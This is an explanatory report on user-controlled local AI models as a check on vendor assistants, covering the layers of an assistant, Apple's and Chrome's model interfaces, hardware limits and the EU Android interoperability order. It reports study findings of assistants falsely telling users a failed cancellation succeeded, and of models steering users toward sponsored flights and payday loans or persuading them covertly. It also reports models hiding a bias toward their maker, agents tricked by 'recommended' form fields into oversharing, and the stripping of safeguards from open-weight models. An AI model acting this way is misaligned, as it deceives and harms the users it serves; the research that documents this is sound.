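# User-controlled local models as a check on vendor-controlled assistants

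## What it means to replace the model inside an assistant

Phones, browsers, smart speakers and messaging apps now come with an AI assistant, a program that answers questions in ordinary language and increasingly carries out tasks, such as booking a table or sending a message. The company that supplies the assistant usually chooses the language model behind it, writes the model's instructions, changes both when it sees fit and can withdraw them. A user could instead replace that model with a different one. The most independent replacement is a *local model*, which runs on hardware the user controls and needs no outside server. A *right to substitute* would legally entitle users to make such a replacement. The case for this right rests on the suspicion that an assistant under its vendor's control will at times act for the vendor rather than the user, and on the hope that a model the user controls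 would act as a check.

### One request, five layers

Suppose someone tells a phone, "move my dentist appointment and tell my sister". The request passes through five layers. The *host* is the product that contains the assistant, here the phone and its operating system, together with the company that controls them. The host wakes the assistant and limits which other apps the assistant can reach. The *harness* is the software around the model. It adds standing instructions to the user's words, looks up relevant memories, lists the available tools (calendar, web browser, messages) and sends all of this to the *model*. The model returns a next step, such as a calendar search for "dentist". The harness runs the search, sends back the result and requests another step, repeating the process until the appointment has moved and a message is ready. *Permissions* determine whether the assistant may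 read the calendar, fill in the dentist's booking form, or send a message without asking first. The *data store* holds the calendar, the contact card that shows who "my sister" is, a note that the user avoids mornings and, afterwards, a record of the conversation.

Most public attention goes to the model, but much of what an assistant can do depends on the harness. *Why the AI Policy Debate Should Focus More on the Harness* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, described the harness as little more than a loop around the model and estimated that a good one improves the same model's results on coding tasks by 10 to 20 percent. Krikorian runs his own assistant on an open-source harness called Hermes. It reads his calendar and lists free slots for a doctor's visit, but he does not let it send email. Given the dentist request, it could find a new time,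 but he would have to write to his sister himself.

| Layer | Who controls it in a vendor's assistant | Who controls it in a user's own assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Host | The phone or platform company | Still the phone or platform company, unless the user replaces the operating system too |
| Harness | The vendor | The user, who installs and configures it |
| Model | The vendor, which can change it overnight | The user, who picks a model and can keep an old version; its developer still shaped it in training |
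| Permissions | The user, within the options that host and vendor offer | The user, within what the host exposes |
| Data store | Largely the vendor, on its own servers and terms | The user, apart from whatever goes to the dentist and the messaging service |

Replacing the model does not change who controls the host. Someone who downloads an excellent model may still find that it cannot read text messages or respond to the phone's side button, because the maker of the operating system controls that access. The European Union's order opening Android to rival assistants concerns this kind of access.

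### Switching off, choosing and replacing

People who call for "user control" over assistants may mean any of three powers. The weakest is the power to switch the assistant off and do its tasks yourself, such as phoning the dentist. *Sovereign AI*, a 2026 post from Mozilla.ai, calls the ability to use no AI at all the most basic level of control. Mozilla.ai is a company in the Mozilla group that makes open-source AI tools, and the post is based on a conversation with its chief executive, John Dickerson. Switching the assistant off ends the vendor's influence but leaves the user without an assistant.

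*Choice from a list* lets the user pick among assistants or models that the host has approved, such as those on a phone's settings page, but not add others. The host sets the conditions for approval and can remove an option, and the alternatives will often come from other vendors with their own interests. *Free substitution* lets the user install any model and give it the same access to the device as the vendor's own.

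The words "local", "open-weight" and "user-controlled" also describe different things, and each can occur without the others. A proprietary model that a browser or phone maker ships with its product, as Google does with Chrome, can run entirely on the owner's machine, but it is neither open-weight nor user-controlled, because the maker chooses it, updates it and keeps its weights private. An *open-weight* model is one whose trained parameters anybody can download, and it may still run on someone else's server under someone else's instructions. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested ten such models in this position, as the assistant for an imaginary travel site with airlines to promote. Published weights also don't put a model within everyone's reach. Dickerson points out that a large frontier model needs chips, energy and expertise that a laptop owner lacks.

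User control can exist without the other two properties, as when a person runs their own harness, sets its permissions and rents a closed model in a distant data centre. Mozilla.ai promotes the idea behind this arrangement with a tool called any-llm, which lets users send the same requests to another company's model by changing one line of configuration. The user controls a great deal, but the company that rents out the model can still alter it or cut off access.

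### The argument for agent advocates

Control of the layers matters because an assistant stands between its user and everyone else. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, start by distinguishing kinds of intermediary. Some represent one side, as a lawyer does, while others go back and forth between two, as a matchmaker does. Intermediaries also differ in whose interests they advance and how much they shape the dealings that pass through them. On this account, the large digital platforms are go-betweens that work for themselves and shape those dealings a great deal by tracking their users, arranging markets to their own advantage, directing attention and writing the rules of conduct.

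An assistant under such a company's control, which Kapoor and colleagues call a *platform agent*, takes over that position and strengthens it. It serves both the user who gives the orders and the company that built it. Today's targeted advertising works on averages and sways few individuals, whereas an assistant learns one person's habits in detail over years of errands. A person who delegates an errand also stops looking at the alternatives, and so loses the chance to notice a bad deal. Switching assistants becomes harder because a new one has no information about the user. The platform can also use the training techniques that keep a model from causing harm to keep users within whatever rules it prefers. Kapoor and colleagues expect this outcome by default, because the platforms already have the users, the data, billions in AI spending to recoup and a market position to defend.

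Their alternative is the *agent advocate*, an agent that the user controls and that acts only for the user. It runs on local hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. When each side of a transaction has its own representative, the platform is no longer the only channel between them. An advocate could read a social-media feed and pass on the useful parts without exposing its user to tracking. It could also combine several services in one place, which would make it easier to leave any of them.

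The paper argues that getting there takes three policies. The first is broad public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms do not own. The paper considers open weights probably essential for this, since a company that rents out a closed model may change its strategy. The second is open standards for safety and for interoperability (the ability of one company's product to work with another's). These would include credentials that tie each agent to someone answerable for it, and clearinghouses that monitor transactions between agents for fraud and collusion. The third is market regulation that stops platforms from shutting advocates out. Regulators could forbid platforms to block agents from their ordinary user interfaces, perhaps require programming interfaces for authorised agents, and apply data-portability rules to assistants from the start.

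These demands stop somewhat short of letting users freely substitute models. If an agent needs credentials before it may act, somebody has to issue them, so the result looks like a long list of approved agents written by someone other than the host.

The paper answers three groups of objections, with uneven success. Some critics doubt that platform agents will be a problem, because agents may stay unreliable or costly, websites may block them, or people may prefer the convenience of a big company's product. The paper replies that even part of the predicted harm would justify moving some way towards advocates, which seems right. Other critics call advocates infeasible. They argue that nobody has worked out how to make an agent reliably loyal, that the companies building advocates will face the same temptations as the platforms, and that earlier attempts to decentralise digital services mostly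 failed. The paper responds with its policy proposals and argues that agents, unlike earlier challengers, can work around the network effects that protect incumbents. That does not settle the case of a supplier that is loyal at first and later turns against its users. A right to substitute would address this more directly, because the user could replace the supplier's agent too.

The remaining objections are that advocates do not address misuse, failures among many interacting agents, or wider social effects such as lost jobs. Kapoor and colleagues accept that advocates target only the harms of platform agents, but call them a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves nobody worse off, given suitable safety rules. This claim depends almost entirely on safety rules that do not yet exist, because Kapoor and colleagues raise the worry that advocates may embolden malicious users and do not rebut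 it.

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service*, make the stronger claim that one system *cannot* both maximise a platform's profit and be a user's trusted agent. They argue that greater capability does not help, because a better model is more effective at pursuing whatever objective it has. They also argue that the agent belongs on the user's device, with help from the cloud, because the facts relevant to a request (meetings, location, budget, what is on the screen) come together only there. Two of them work at Huawei, which makes phones and would remain the host under this scheme. The impossibility claim is too strong, because a vendor funded by subscriptions has different incentives from one funded by advertising, even if neither has exactly the user's.

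An alternative is to keep the vendor's model but change the vendor's duties. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes holding companies that design and deploy conversational assistants to a fiduciary standard, the duty of loyalty that binds a lawyer or trustee. This would help people who never change a default setting, which the freedom to replace the model would not do by itself. But an adviser with a duty of care might refuse a lawful request, such as one for tips on the best vape, for the user's own good.

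Krikorian's version, "owning versus renting", is the least technical. He told Hendrix that people who pay monthly for ChatGPT or Claude rent access from companies whose incentives may differ from theirs. He wants "seven billion AGIs" rather than seven, meaning a capable system on each person's side. He would leave the expensive frontier work to the large laboratories and move everyday use to open systems that run locally, without a network connection. Mozilla has an interest in that outcome because Mozilla.ai makes tools for it.

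### Evidence on steered advice

All of these arguments assume that a vendor's interests can influence the assistant's advice. Maier and colleagues note that Google extended ads to the AI Overviews in its desktop search in May 2025, and that OpenAI began a trial of ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. So far the companies have been cautious. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), official documentation describes clearly labelled units, such as ads below ChatGPT's answers for some users of its Free and Go plans. The experiments on sponsorship show what happens when a company instructs its model to promote something, but they are not evidence that Google or OpenAI does this inside answers.

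*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models in a mock flight-booking service. The *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a harness places ahead of the user's words, encouraged the model to favour certain airlines without ordering it to. The model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a non-sponsored one at little more than half the price. The study ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 percent for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and 28 percent for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus. Models recommended the sponsored flight in 64 percent of cases when the customer's details suggested wealth, and in 49 percent when the customer was poorer. In another test, the customer was in financial trouble and the instructions promoted payday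 lenders. Nine of ten models recommended the loans in at least 60 percent of trials, while Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did.

Maier and colleagues repeated the flight test on ten open-weight models and found an average sponsored rate of 47 percent, with a range from 17 to 81. The exact level depends on the grader, and a different model scoring the same replies put the average at 71 percent. The average fell to 1 percent when the user added one sentence, at most thirty tokens (word fragments) long, asking for a neutral table of all the flights and then the cheapest acceptable one. Open weights therefore did not keep the models from favoring the sponsor, and a user who knew what to ask did not need a new model. Most users do not know what to ask, however, and a person in distress who receives a payday-loan recommendation is poorly placed to compare alternatives.

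Real customers respond to such promotion. In two preregistered experiments with 2,012 people, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, let each participant choose an e-book to keep from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were "sponsored". With an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored titles higher, 22.4 percent chose one. With a chatbot that merely listed them first, the figure was only slightly higher, at 26.8 percent. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade, it rose to 61.2 percent. Adding a warning and "Sponsored" labels lowered it only to 55.5 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants rarely noticed the promotion when the chatbot was instructed to hide its intent, and their average score for spotting the promoted books was below 10 percent. The stakes were low,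 and similar shares of each group kept their book when offered a dollar instead. Still, the result is evidence against relying on labels alone.

An assistant can favor its vendor even when no sponsor is involved. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked models to attach either their own name or a rival's to a list of good and bad words. On the public ChatGPT site, GPT-4o favored GPT over Gemini on 98 percent of items. Through OpenAI's programming interface, where no system prompt told the model what it was, it did so on 53 percent, close to chance. Adding a line that correctly identified the model restored the preference (94 percent), and a line that identified it as Gemini reversed the preference almost completely. Four open-weight families showed the same general pattern. Word association is quite different from advice, but the effect also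 appeared when models evaluated job candidates and technology proposals.

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested a case closer to advice, in which a user thinking of investing in an AI company asks how likely the "AI bubble" is to pop. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, their maker, than when it was OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest in its reasoning but seldom acknowledged that its estimate was biased. Betley and colleagues describe many of the effects they found as small and warn against using them to rank companies, because they developed most of the tests on Claude.

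The steering in these experiments comes from two layers. Sponsorship and declared identity enter through the harness, in instructions that the user of a vendor's assistant normally never sees. People who write their own instructions avoid this steering whichever model they use. The tilt that Betley and colleagues found doesn't come from a sponsor's instruction and probably comes from training. Switching models replaces it with whatever leanings the new developer's training left.

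Outsiders can also steer an assistant, even when the user owns the model. In *SovereignPA-Bench*, Liu (2026) tested 17 open-weight models as a user's own booking agent on a simulated platform. An episode succeeded only if the agent made the right booking, shared nothing unnecessary, asked for consent where the user's rules required it, stayed within its spending authority and reported truthfully. Success rates ranged from 2 to 82 percent, while a simple rule-based program scored 100. Adding two unneeded fields marked "recommended" to a form raised the share of episodes with an unnecessary disclosure from 2.4 to 58 percent. If the dentist's booking page asked for an employer and an income, many of these agents would supply them. The users were also synthetic, and the models ran with extended reasoning off or low, so the exact rates may not carry over to real use.

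### Four ways a local model could act as a check

The simplest check on a vendor's assistant is to switch to another one if, for example, it starts promoting a chain of dental clinics. *Sovereign AI* recommends that organisations keep an open-weight model ready as a fallback, even if they never run it by default, because providers can and do turn off access. The obstacle to switching is moving the assistant's memory of the user. In Liu's benchmark, all 17 models received the user's instructions, past preferences and personal details in the same plain-text form, so nothing technical ties this information to one model. Whether a real user can move it depends on the vendor's export function, which is why Kapoor and colleagues want portability rules. Switching also depends on whether the local model is good enough for the job.

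A user can also keep the vendor's model, ask a local model the same question, and look more closely when the answers differ. This works well when the user can check the facts, such as the prices of two flights, but badly for matters of taste. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) found that GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek have stable favourites. In at least half of the topics, each model placed its preferred entity among its top five recommendations more than 80 percent of the time. Two assistants may therefore disagree even if neither has been corrupted, or agree because they share a bias. A more precise test, following Betley and colleagues, is to change a single fact in the question, such as the company's name, and compare the answers. This requires no local model, but it takes many repetitions to distinguish a small bias from chance.

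Local control helps most with inspection. The user can read the harness's instructions, see what data leaves the machine, check the log of actions and rerun a question on an unchanged model. Asking the assistant to explain itself is a poor substitute. In Liu's cancellation tests, where the platform put obstacles in the way, 440 attempts failed, and in 184 of those the agent told the user that the subscription was cancelled. A log would have exposed the error. Reading the billions of numbers in an open-weight model does not reveal a preference for one brand, however, so the user still has to find leanings by testing. Inspecting a local model also doesn't show how the vendor's model works, but it does give the user a fixed point for comparison.

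The last check is bargaining power, which could protect even people who never install anything. Kapoor and colleagues argue that access rules would give users "a real threat of exit". A vendor that cannot tell which customers would leave has reason to treat all of them better. No measurement yet supports this argument from incentives, and it holds only if the threat is credible. Krikorian currently puts the cost of running his own assistant at about $1,500 a month. He guesses that moving it from a remote data centre to the graphics chip in his laptop might cut that to $50, still too much for most people. Kapoor and colleagues assume that few users will build their own agent and expect small companies to build on open models for them. On that view, whether the threat is credible depends on finished products that ordinary people can install, and on hosts that let those products in.

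Replacing the model also carries two main risks, security failures and misuse. People who run their own assistant become responsible for defending software that can read private messages and act on them, and this has gone badly for many users of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant. Users can also strip an open-weight model of its safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop it from helping with harmful acts), and a right to substitute could give such a model the same access to a device as the vendor's own.

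## Swapping models in practice: Apple's developer protocol and Chrome's built-in model

To replace an assistant's model, a user needs software that accepts other models and a substitute that works about as well. In 2026 Apple and Google each introduced an interface that separates a program from the model behind it. The app developer chooses the model in Apple's interface and the browser selects it in Google's, but neither company lets the user choose. The debate over Google's interface also raised a technical problem that user choice would not solve, which is that developers write their instructions for one model and those instructions may work badly on another.

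### Apple's protocol

Since 2025, Apple's Foundation Models framework, a set of programming tools, has let apps use the small language model on Apple devices. In June 2026 Apple opened it to almost any other model. Apple's *Bring an LLM provider to the Foundation Models framework* (2026), a recorded talk for developers, shows how an app switches between them. The app creates a model, passes it to a "session" and asks the session to respond. To switch models, the developer rewrites only the line that creates the model. That line can select Apple's on-device model, a larger Apple model on the company's servers, a model that ships with the app, or an open-weight model identified by its name on Hugging Face, a website that hosts thousands of them. Anthropic and Google are supplying packages that add Claude and Gemini in the same way.

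This works because every model's package follows the *LanguageModel protocol*, a list of what the package must provide. One part of the package describes the model's abilities and settings, and another, the executor, runs the model. For each request, the framework gives the executor a transcript of the conversation with six kinds of entry: the developer's instructions, the user's prompts, and the model's reasoning, tool calls, tool results and responses. The executor translates these into roles that the model understands. For example, if a model recognises only "system", "user" and "assistant", the executor can label the instructions "system" and put the tool calls and their results under "assistant". The executor then sends the answer back piece by piece. If the model cannot do exactly what the app asked, for example because the developer set a length limit too short for a form the model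 has to fill in, the executor should approximate the request or return an error.

The app's developer decides which model to use. Apple says the goal is to give developers who use Swift, its programming language, "the freedom to choose the model that's right for their app". It advises developers to make the privacy implications clear, because users deserve to know whether a model runs on the device or in the cloud. It does not ask developers to let users choose the model.

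A developer could let users connect their own local model fairly easily. Apple's *What’s new in the Foundation Models framework* (2026) announces a connector for any server that uses the Chat Completions format, which most programs for running local models also support. An app could have a settings page where users enter the address of their own machine. The financial incentives mostly favour Apple's models, though. Developers typically pay for each token they send to Claude or Gemini, whereas Apple's server model is free for those with fewer than two million first-time downloads. MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Major AI and Developer Tool Updates* (2026) calls this free access the main announcement of the event. An open-weight model on the device has no charge per request either, but it can add gigabytes to the app's download, while Apple's on-device model is already installed.

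The protocol does not appear to extend to Apple's own assistant, Siri AI, which Apple has kept off European iPhones. In the Apple developer forum thread *Foundation Models framework*, a developer asked whether a model supplied by an app could also power Siri AI's actions across the system, or only work within that app. An Apple engineer replied with a link to a conference session. Apple's session on model packages covers only models inside an app. A dentist's booking app could use an open-weight model to understand "move my appointment", but the model would not gain access to the user's messages, so it could not text the user's sister about the change.

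### Chrome's built-in model

Chrome's Prompt API lets a web page ask the browser for a session with a model on the visitor's own computer, send it requests in ordinary language, and get text back. Google's *The Prompt API* (2025) suggests uses such as sorting news articles into categories or extracting event details for a calendar. *Intent to Ship* (Bogadi, 2026), an April message to the mailing list for Chrome's engine, proposed turning the feature on for all desktop users in Chrome 148. It argues that a shared, built-in model is easier for developers to use and saves bandwidth and disk space because each site no longer has to supply its own.

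Chrome's built-in model is Google's Gemini Nano. PiunikaWeb (2026) describes a version with 4 billion parameters that can take in 9,216 tokens at a time, a few thousand words. Google requires at least 22 GB of free disk space and either more than 4 GB of graphics memory or 16 GB of ordinary memory with four processor cores. When PiunikaWeb's writer tried to enable it on an M2 MacBook Air, Chrome reported that the laptop did not meet the requirements.

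Users have little control over Chrome's built-in model. According to 9to5Google (2026), Chrome selects a version to suit the hardware, updates it in the background and deletes it when the disk is nearly full. If a user deletes the file, Chrome downloads it again unless they also turn off on-device AI in the settings.

The off switch is the only real control, since 9to5Google mentions no setting for choosing a different model. The security company TrendAI objects in *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime* that Chrome installs the 4.27 GB file without asking and that any secure website can then run the model without requesting consent. However, a page can open a session only if the user has recently interacted with it, for example by clicking, according to MDN's *Prompt API*, a reference page for web developers.

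Chrome's built-in model offers some of the privacy of a local model, because text can stay on the user's computer. PiunikaWeb reports that a developer named Arnav Gupta made the model available to programs outside the browser on the same machine. His work doesn't let people use a different model in Chrome.

Google defends this arrangement. When a Microsoft engineer asked for a way to specify model versions, Reilly Grant of the Chrome team replied in the thread Bogadi started: "The browser picks the model." If every developer chose a model, he argued, users would have to download and store many large files. He was open to revealing the model's version to web pages, but worried that sites would then check for particular versions instead of the abilities they need.

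### The objections from other browser makers

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, formally opposes the Prompt API. According to the news site CyberInsider, Mozilla's Jake Archibald argues that developers adapt their prompts to the quirks of whichever model they test. He gave the example of his home automation system, which reads announcements aloud in a British voice. A Gemini model wrote them in a very American style. When he told it that the voice was British, it produced a caricature of British speech, so he added instructions to tone that down. Another model might not have needed those corrections, and might overcorrect if given them.

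If many sites tune their prompts to Gemini Nano, a browser with a different model will seem broken, even if its model is better. The browser's maker would then have to license Google's model or imitate its quirks. Maciej Stachowiak, who leads work on Apple's browser engine WebKit, called this risk "calcification" and asked what Google would do if it happened.

Archibald also objected to Google's usage policy, which developers must acknowledge before they use the API. It forbids some legal content and doesn't make clear who is responsible when a visitor's text breaks the rules. He also found Google's evidence of enthusiasm among developers thin. Grant later conceded that his team had "dropped the ball" on publishing developers' feedback.

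Rick Byers of Google replied that doing nothing also has a downside, because people may leave the web for closed chatbot apps if web pages cannot offer similar features. He added that Chrome could deliberately break sites' dependence on one model's quirks, as it has done with other browser features. Domenic Denicola, who designed the API before he left Google, agreed that the usage policy is unsuitable but supported the launch. He expects developers to treat the model as an optional extra, and thinks differences between browsers' models will encourage them to write prompts that work on several models.

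That last argument depends on other browsers taking part, and so far they mostly have not. Microsoft had worked with Google on the API and planned to use its own model for it in Edge. But in late April Alex Russell, an engineer on Edge, wrote that Microsoft's experiments with alternative models gave no assurance that image and audio features would work consistently across them. He said Edge would turn the API off for now and keep it as a trial. Grant warned that this would guarantee developers tested only with Chrome. He is probably right, and that also strengthens Mozilla's objection.

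W3C TAG's *Prompt API* (2025), an earlier review by the World Wide Web Consortium's architecture group, raised the same problem. Denicola pointed out that the review quoted passages that did not exist, and the group apologised and reopened it. But he did not dispute its central complaint, which rests on a statement in Google's description of the API that it would not guarantee quality, stability or interoperability between browsers.

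### Why a standard interface is not enough

An interface standardises the form of requests and replies, but a model's behaviour comes from its training. Two models that accept the same message may differ in how literally they follow instructions, how much they write, when they call a tool and what they refuse to do. Developers learn these behaviours by trial and error and add a sentence to the prompt whenever something goes wrong, so the prompt gradually fills with corrections for one model's mistakes.

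Developers can reduce the problem by restricting the form of the answer. The Prompt API lets a page require, for example, a number between 0 and 5, and one of Google's examples uses this to turn a restaurant review into a rating. Any model would then return a number that the page can read. But one model might give the review a 4 and another a 5, so a page that displays only five-star reviews would show different reviews depending on the model.

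The public tests for the Prompt API mainly check whether its commands work as specified. Mike Wasserman of the Chrome team ran them by hand and reported that 90 of the 95 tests for the features due to launch passed. The tests don't measure whether two models give equally useful answers, and in May 2026 the group that approves new features for Chrome's engine asked the team to address that question. The group wanted an open set of evaluations based on real uses, an open-source version that performs about as well as Chrome's, and reports of what breaks when Google changes the model. It also asked whether the team would accept changes that break existing sites if they made browsers more compatible.

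Google will produce some of this evidence itself, because it also replaces the model. Chrome moved from the second version of Gemini Nano to the third during the trial, and Google's *Built-in AI Early Preview Program* invites developers to test Gemma 4, from Google's open-weight family, behind the same interface. If pages keep working after these changes, that will be some evidence that they could also work with a model the user chose.

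Other proposals let the developer name the model. Mozilla has suggested trying this in a browser extension first, according to daily.dev. Web Models API's *Models belong in every browser* proposes that a page request an exact release of an open-weight model. The user would grant or refuse access, and the browser would run that release or report that it could not. Any change to the weights or default settings would get a new name. This would solve the problem of mismatched prompts, but only by preventing the user from substituting a different model.

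Some products accept a user's own model. Brave, a browser based on Chrome's open-source code, lets people connect its assistant to a model on their computer, and the code editor VS Code can use local models through Ollama, a program that runs them. VS Code also adjusts its standing instructions to suit the model the user selects. A substitute model needs this adjustment to work well, and whoever maintains the harness has to make it. A right to replace only the model could give users a worse assistant, because the vendor's unchanged instructions may not suit the model they chose. Users would be better off if they could also edit the instructions, or replace the harness along with the model.

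### What a home computer can run

The memory that a model needs depends on its number of parameters and the precision with which the computer stores each one:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often release models with 16 bits per parameter, but rounding the parameters to 4 bits usually reduces quality only modestly. At 4 bits, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 4 GB, and one with 70 billion takes up 35 GB. Chrome's 4.27 GB file has about 8.5 bits for each of Gemini Nano's 4 billion parameters, if 4 billion is the full count.

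Speed depends mostly on how fast the computer can read its memory. To produce each token, an ordinary model has to read all of its weights once, so the upper limit is:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The table applies this formula to three machines, using their published bandwidth. Real speeds are lower.

| Machine | Memory bandwidth | 8 billion parameters at 4 bits | 70 billion parameters at 4 bits |
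|---|---|---|---|
| MacBook Air (M2) | 100 GB per second | 25 tokens per second | Does not fit |
| Mac with a top M4 Max chip | 546 GB per second | 137 tokens per second | 16 tokens per second |
| PC with an Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics card | 1,792 GB per second | 448 tokens per second | Does not fit in the card's 32 GB |

Even 16 tokens per second is faster than most people read, but it is slow for an assistant that reasons at length before it acts. A task that uses 10,000 tokens of reasoning and tool calls would take more than ten minutes on the Mac with the larger model.

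Some models read less memory per token because they use only a fraction of their parameters each time. A "mixture of experts" model with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time, still needs 15 GB of memory at 4 bits, but it reads only about 1.5 GB per token, so it can run about as fast as a much smaller model.

Long conversations take extra memory because the model stores intermediate results for every token it has read. For Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, these take up about 131 kilobytes per token at 16 bits. A conversation of 32,000 tokens adds about 4.2 GB, slightly more than the compressed weights. The computer must read these results as well as the weights, so generation slows to roughly half its original speed.

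### How good local models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2025 that the best models able to run on one top gaming card matched the leading models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It compared them on tests of scientific and general knowledge, on a combined index, and on a site where people vote for the better of two answers. If the same lag holds in December 2026, such a card can now run models about as good as the best of late 2025 or the first half of 2026. Epoch cautions that the real gap may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks.

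Efficiency has also improved quickly. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon et al., 2025) tested local models on different chips with real-world requests and divided their accuracy by the power they used. This ratio rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025 because both models and chips improved. Local chips still had room to improve by a factor of about 1.5 compared with data-centre systems. The ratio matters for battery life and electricity bills, but it does not show how often a local model is right, because it can rise when power use falls and accuracy stays the same.

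Most of this evidence concerns single answers. Errands are harder for an assistant because they take many steps, and a small difference in accuracy at each step can become a large difference in how often the whole task succeeds. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 98 percent of the time will complete the task only 36 percent of the time, while one that is right 99.5 percent of the time will complete it 78 percent of the time. The wide spread of success rates in Liu's booking tests fits this pattern. Small context windows add to the difficulty because a few web pages and emails could fill Gemini Nano's 9,216 tokens before the assistant finishes a task such as moving the dentist's appointment.

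In Apple's own demonstration, a crafts app uses the on-device model to identify the materials in a photo, then switches to the larger server model to suggest new projects. Users with a local model could divide their work similarly, keeping summaries, searches of private notes and simple messages on their own machine and sending longer tasks elsewhere. They would still depend on a vendor for the tasks in which an assistant has the most freedom to act.

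More expensive hardware narrows the gap, but few people own it. Epoch put the price of an RTX 5090 at just under $2,500 in 2025 for the graphics card alone, and memory has become more expensive since then. Someone with an ordinary laptop can run a model with about 8 billion parameters at no extra cost. That is enough to check a vendor's answer to a simple question, but probably not to replace the vendor's assistant on long tasks.

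## The EU order opening Android to rival assistants

Even a good local model makes a poor assistant without access to the phone's calendar and messages, and the maker of the operating system controls that access. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, ordered Google to give rival assistants the same access to Android as its own assistant, Gemini. The Commission aimed to promote competition between companies, and the order only partly helps people who want to run their own open-weight model. They could start their assistant by voice and run the model on the phone without anyone's approval. But the most useful abilities, such as acting inside other apps, depend on a certificate or on a bypass that Google opposes.

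### The law and the procedure

The order applies the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 law that sets duties for large platform companies that the Commission has designated as *gatekeepers*. Alphabet, Google's parent company, is one, and its designation covers Android. The duties apply in advance, whereas ordinary antitrust enforcement can take a decade to produce a remedy, according to Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank.

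Article 6(7) of the act requires interoperability. If a gatekeeper's own services can use a feature of its operating system or virtual assistant, the gatekeeper must let other providers of services and hardware use it too, effectively and free of charge. But the gatekeeper may take "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" to keep interoperability from compromising the integrity of its system, if it justifies them. Much of the legal argument about the Android order concerns what "integrity" covers.

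The rule is general and doesn't specify which buttons, sensors and databases Google has to share. The European Commission can settle such details in a *specification decision*. According to its *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android*, the Commission must send the gatekeeper its preliminary findings within three months of opening proceedings, publish draft measures for comment, and finish within six months. It opened the Android proceedings on 27 January 2026 and issued the draft measures on 27 April.

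The final measures bind Google, but they are not a finding that it broke the law. The European Commission's press release, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), explains that specification proceedings carry no fines. The act does allow fines later if a gatekeeper fails to carry out the measures.

### Eleven features in four groups

About 60 percent of mobile users in the EU have an Android device. The European Commission argues in *Alphabet specification proceedings*, a page of questions and answers, that Gemini has almost exclusive use of the features that make an assistant attractive on Android, such as starting by voice and taking actions in other apps. The order covers eleven features for starting an assistant and giving it information, ways to act and computing resources.

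| Group | Feature | What a rival assistant can do | May Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Long press on the home button | Open over whatever is on the screen | No |
| Invocation | Always-on wake word | Start when the user says its name, even with the screen off | No |
| Context | Central access to app data | Search data that apps keep on the phone and agree to share | Yes |
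| Context | Context-aware intelligence | Make unprompted suggestions based on the screen, location and other signals | Yes |
| Context | Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| Actions | Structured integration | Perform tasks that other apps offer to assistants, such as "send a message" | Yes |
| Actions | Screen automation | Operate other apps in a separate window by imitating a user | Yes |
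| Actions | System integration | Change settings such as brightness or "do not disturb" | Yes |
| Resources | Google's on-device models | Use them with the same performance as Google's services | No |
| Resources | Other on-device models | Install and run them on the same hardware terms as Google's | No |
| Resources | Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

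Users decide which assistants to install and which features each may use. Google must provide access to the eleven features free of charge on every make of Android phone, and it may not reserve a feature for the default assistant or make the settings for it needlessly awkward. When Gemini gains a new function within one of these features, Google must make it available to rivals at the same time. The order does not require better hardware, so phones without the chip needed for wake words will still not support them.

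Developers of other apps choose which data and tasks to offer to assistants, but Google has to open certain apps of its own, including Gmail, Calendar, Maps, Messages and Phone. Screen automation covers many of the tasks that developers don't offer. For example, if a dentist's booking app offers nothing to assistants, an assistant could still open the app, find the appointment and press the buttons.

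Google must deliver almost all of this in Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. It has until Android 19, or 1 August 2028, to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once.

Daring Fireball's *European Commission* (2026), a blog post strongly critical of the order, describes it as turning rival assistants from apps into system software. The post notes that some of the required access goes deeper than what macOS and Windows give to outside programs. That is a fair account of the order's ambition, which is also why the order matters for local models.

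### Two features for local models

One of the two features concerns the models that Google already builds into Android and opens to other developers, including the Gemini Nano family, which Chrome also uses. The order will guarantee rival assistants equal access to these models, for instance in speed. An assistant could then summarise a private message on the phone without downloading its own model. As in Chrome, the user would gain some privacy but no choice of model.

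The other feature comes closer to a right to substitute, because it lets third parties install and run their own models with the same access to the phone's hardware, and the same freedom to run in the background, as Google's models. Google's models currently run through AICore, an Android system service that manages them and gives them access to the phone's AI chip. An ordinary app that brings its own model competes for memory with every other app, and Android may shut it down when the user switches away from it.

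Third parties may also share a model centrally with other apps. One 4 GB file could then serve an email program, a notes app and an assistant. That would remove much of the storage problem that Reilly Grant raised in the debate over Chrome, though each app's developer would still decide whether to use the shared model.

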